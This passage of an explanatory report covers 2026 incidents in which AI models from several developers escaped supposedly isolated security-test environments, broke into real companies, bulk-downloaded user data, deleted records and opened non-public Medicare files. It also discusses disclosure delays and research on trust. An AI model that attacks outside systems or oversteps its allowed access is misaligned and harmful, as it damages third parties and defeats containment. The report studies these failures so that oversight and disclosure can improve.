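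The hospital would want to know whether a product it could buy would behave like this. OpenAI reports that the attack did not affect customers' data, and that the agents ran without the safeguards in its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial coding agent could cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. This result is encouraging, but the developer again ran the test itself.

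### One testing company and four developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all used Irregular, a security-testing company, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. In one type of test, a model tries to break into the computers of a fictional company. Anthropic relied on Irregular's machines being cut off from the internet and told its models that they were. The machines actually had internet access because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

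Neither company noticed for months. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its old test records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. It told Irregular and the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. One victim had not responded by then, and the other two had been unaware of the intrusions.

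It is hard to find any evidence behind the belief that the test environment was isolated from the internet. Anthropic conceded that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described keeping models off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures".

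Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, but readers could not tell from that figure that the search had missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these records in August while collecting material for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and reports finding nothing else as serious.

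When Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in September, it also took back part of its July explanation. It had written that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since the models believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied on what the models said they believed. It also disclosed that one model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account of that incident had mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but no deletions.

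Anthropic attributes the weaknesses of its first analysis to its wish to disclose quickly. That seems a reasonable trade-off, provided that the company later publishes the less favorable findings, as it did here. The September report also bears on system cards, because Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models could misbehave this badly. A buyer who read those results carefully would have had no warning either.

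OpenAI reported an incident in Irregular's tests on 4 August, and Meta disclosed one in the same week. Google's models had broken into three companies in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular says it told all the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the breaches only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew.

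Press reports give two reasons for Google's silence. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, relaying the Guardian, gives the reason as the absence of damage to the companies. (Antena 3 also links Irregular to the attack on Hugging Face, which actually came from OpenAI's own test environment.)

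Both reasons depend on Google's statement that Gemini stopped in all three cases. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that before stopping, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one protected system and used login details it had found online to get into two others. If stopping at that point counts as a safety check that worked, the check took effect only after Gemini had broken in.

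Three cases are also too few to show that Gemini reliably stops. A model that carried on 63% of the time would still stop in all three cases about 5% of the time, if the cases were independent, by the calculation used earlier for clean test results. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

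Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests, and a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company won't restore it until it has a new way to contain them. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that the environment is sealed before every test, tell the model what it must not touch, and monitor it in real time. These changes are sensible, but developers still depend on a few specialist firms. A mistake at one company exposed outsiders to four developers' models, and each developer could have caught it by checking.

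### Files on an Australian health portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal's operators were relying on their own access controls and, like Hugging Face, on OpenAI to keep its agents away from other people's systems. The Australian government learned of the access on 10 September, 84 days later.

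That figure combines the time before OpenAI noticed with the time it then took to tell the government. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, and deciding in advance who must tell the victim, and how soon, could shorten the second. On 28 July, OpenAI said that it was finding other cases of access to outside accounts in a review of its models' activity, and that it would continue to notify the owners of the services. The government heard about the Medicare files 44 days after that statement. Either OpenAI had already found the access to those files by 28 July, which would make the delay hard to excuse, or its review was slower or narrower than the statement suggested.

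This is the most uncomfortable case for the hospital, which holds health records and could be in the same position as the Australian portal even if it buys no AI product.

### A conventional data theft

In November 2025, an intruder stole data about OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, a company OpenAI used to analyse visits to the website where those customers manage their accounts. Mixpanel discovered the intruder on 9 November and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the theft the next day. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said the thief had not obtained passwords, API keys, payment details or conversations with its models. It stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing the security of its other suppliers.

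Many of OpenAI's customers had probably never heard of the supplier they were relying on, and the hospital may be in the same position with its own agent. But OpenAI's customers could quickly find out what the thief had taken and what to do, which was mainly to watch for fraudulent emails. Removing Mixpanel also ended their exposure through that company.

Changing a model's behaviour is much less certain. Anthropic built a simulation based on its most worrying incident and tested several models in it. The model responsible for the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet.

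### How long disclosure took

The table shows delays from the start of each incident, except for Mixpanel, where the delay runs from when the company noticed the intruder. A dash means that the accounts described here do not give the date.

| Incident | Date of incident | Discovery | Owner of the data or system told | Public told | Delay until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face found out itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days and 10 days |
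| Anthropic's first three incidents | April or later | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, but one had not responded by 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | By September | September | More than 7 months |
| Meta's incident | — | — | — | Early August | — |
| Google's three incidents | May | Irregular told Google in late July | — | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |
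| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | — | 84 days until the government knew |
| Theft from Mixpanel | By 9 November 2025 | Mixpanel, 9 November | 26 November (OpenAI's customers) | 26 November | 17 days from discovery |

Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its first three incidents, and six days to go from discovery to a public statement about the three. For Google, at least seven weeks passed between Irregular's warning and public confirmation. A buyer who looks only at the time from discovery to disclosure will miss most of Anthropic's delay but very little of Hugging Face's.

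Legal deadlines also depend on someone discovering the breach. EU data protection law generally requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, so the deadline may never begin for a supplier that doesn't search its records. The hospital's contract should therefore require regular searches as well as prompt notification, and every notice should give the dates of the incident and its discovery.

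### How people's trust is measured

There is little evidence of how far these incidents changed people's trust in AI. No published poll seems to have put the same question about the security of AI to comparable samples before and after July 2026, so the size of any fall in trust is unknown.

Earlier surveys provide a partial baseline. Gallup questioned 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security. It asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. They preferred to keep the rules by 80% to 9%. The question was about policy, so the answers do not directly measure trust in AI companies, since somebody could trust these companies and still want rules, or distrust them and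 think rules useless.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked about trust more directly in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and that people had more confidence in the technical ability of AI than in its safety and security. KPMG, the consultancy that supported the study, sells advice on managing AI, although the University of Melbourne led the research.

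Gillespie and colleagues also compared their results in 17 countries with a 2022 survey and found that people had become less trusting and more worried. A lower figure in late 2026 could therefore reflect that decline rather than the Hugging Face incident. It could also be due to chance. If two polls each question 1,000 randomly chosen people and about half express trust, a difference of up to 4.4 percentage points is within the usual margin of error.

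A better poll would ask the same people again, about something specific, such as whether they expect an AI company to tell them promptly if one of its agents opens their medical records. It would also ask whether they had heard of the incidents. If trust fell as much among people who hadn't heard of them as among those who had, the incidents probably weren't the main cause.

Researchers can also look at what people do. *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) examines purchases at a retailer that had announced a breach. Customers spent less, and some moved their purchases to the retailer's sales channels that the breach had not affected. A survey question about trust in the retailer might have missed this fairly precise response.

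Buying behaviour is harder to interpret for AI. A hospital that has spent a year connecting an agent to its records may keep using it after a breach because replacing it would be expensive, even if its staff no longer trust the supplier. A new customer might sign up for the price or the quality of the drafting without thinking about security.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by changing one thing at a time. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about ways an organisation might use AI. A certification label increased people's trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but was less able to ease doubts about a model's performance.

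The experiment can't show whether a label helps people choose a safer system, because it didn't include secure and insecure versions. Suppose a label raises the share of buyers who pick a secure agent from 50% to 70%. If it also raises the share who pick an insecure agent by the same amount, it has increased trust without helping buyers tell the two apart. Researchers could measure this by building both kinds of agent, having a real assessor decide which ones get the label, and counting how often buyers end up with the insecure one. Edelman's study of website seals suggests that the result would depend heavily on the assessor.

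Surveys by companies that sell certification have a similar gap. In the research BSI cited, business leaders were predicting how they would react to a label, and a persuasive question can influence a prediction more easily than it can influence an actual purchase.

### What restores trust after a breach

Controlled experiments on repairing trust mostly study trust between people, so they are only a rough guide to trust in companies and their software. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had participants play a repeated game in which they could pass money to a partner, who then decided how much to return. When the partner behaved selfishly at first and then fairly for several rounds, trust recovered, and it recovered faster if the partner promised to change. But when the partner had also deceived the participants, trust never recovered completely, even after a promise,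 an apology and a run of fair behaviour.

If the same pattern holds for AI companies, a misleading account of an incident could do more lasting damage than the incident itself. That would be a reason for Anthropic to correct its July explanation openly, and for any developer to avoid confident statements in the first few days after an incident. A customer who learns about a breach from a newspaper may also see the company's silence as deception, even though silence differs from the deception in the experiment.

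In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a supposed mistake, but a denial worked better after a supposed act of dishonesty. They showed participants an interview with an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some participants heard that the applicant had misunderstood the rules, and others that the applicant had broken them on purpose.

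Companies therefore have an incentive to describe a failure as a mistake, whatever caused it. A "misconfiguration" is much easier to apologise for than a decision to carry on after an alert. The experiment also shows that trust can be restored in people who don't deserve it, since a denial could help a dishonest applicant as well as an innocent one. A regulator that judged a company's recovery by its poll numbers would reward good public relations.

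The hospital can ask for evidence that is harder to fake than an apology. After an incident, a supplier could let an outside team test the repair with attacks the supplier hasn't seen. It could publish the results, including the failures, and repeat the test six months later. Testers could check OpenAI's 30-minute rule by triggering false emergencies without warning and recording how often staff paused the work. A good record over a year would be real evidence, similar to the run of fair behaviour that restored trust in the game.

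### When less trust is the right response

A fall in trust is damage only if the earlier level of trust was justified. Before July, anyone who took "isolated test environment" to mean that a model could not reach the outside world was trusting too much, because OpenAI's agents had been reaching it from such environments since May and Claude since January. People who now trust such statements less have corrected a mistake, even if the companies feel it as a loss.

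The incidents can also reduce trust too much. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without their commercial safeguards, in a test that rewarded breaking into things, so they are weak evidence that an assistant drafting referrals will attack other hospitals. The incidents also provide little evidence about whether a stranger's email could hijack the hospital's agent, which was the hospital's original worry. But they are good reason to doubt a supplier that offers its own description of a barrier as proof that it works, and to ask who would notice if the barrier failed.

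The most damaging mistake would be to punish the companies that disclosed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had been one of the only AI developers without a disclosed security lapse. For most of August and the first half of September, a hospital that ranked developers by how few incidents they had disclosed would have put Google near the top, although Google's models had broken into three companies in May. Google's record would have looked just as clean if the break-ins had never happened, so it gave no reason to trust Google.

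If buyers reward that kind of record, the next developer to find something in its logs will have a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had announced one, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic searched for them. The hospital should therefore be suspicious of a supplier that lists no past incidents, unless the supplier can show how it searched, which records it covered and who checked the result.
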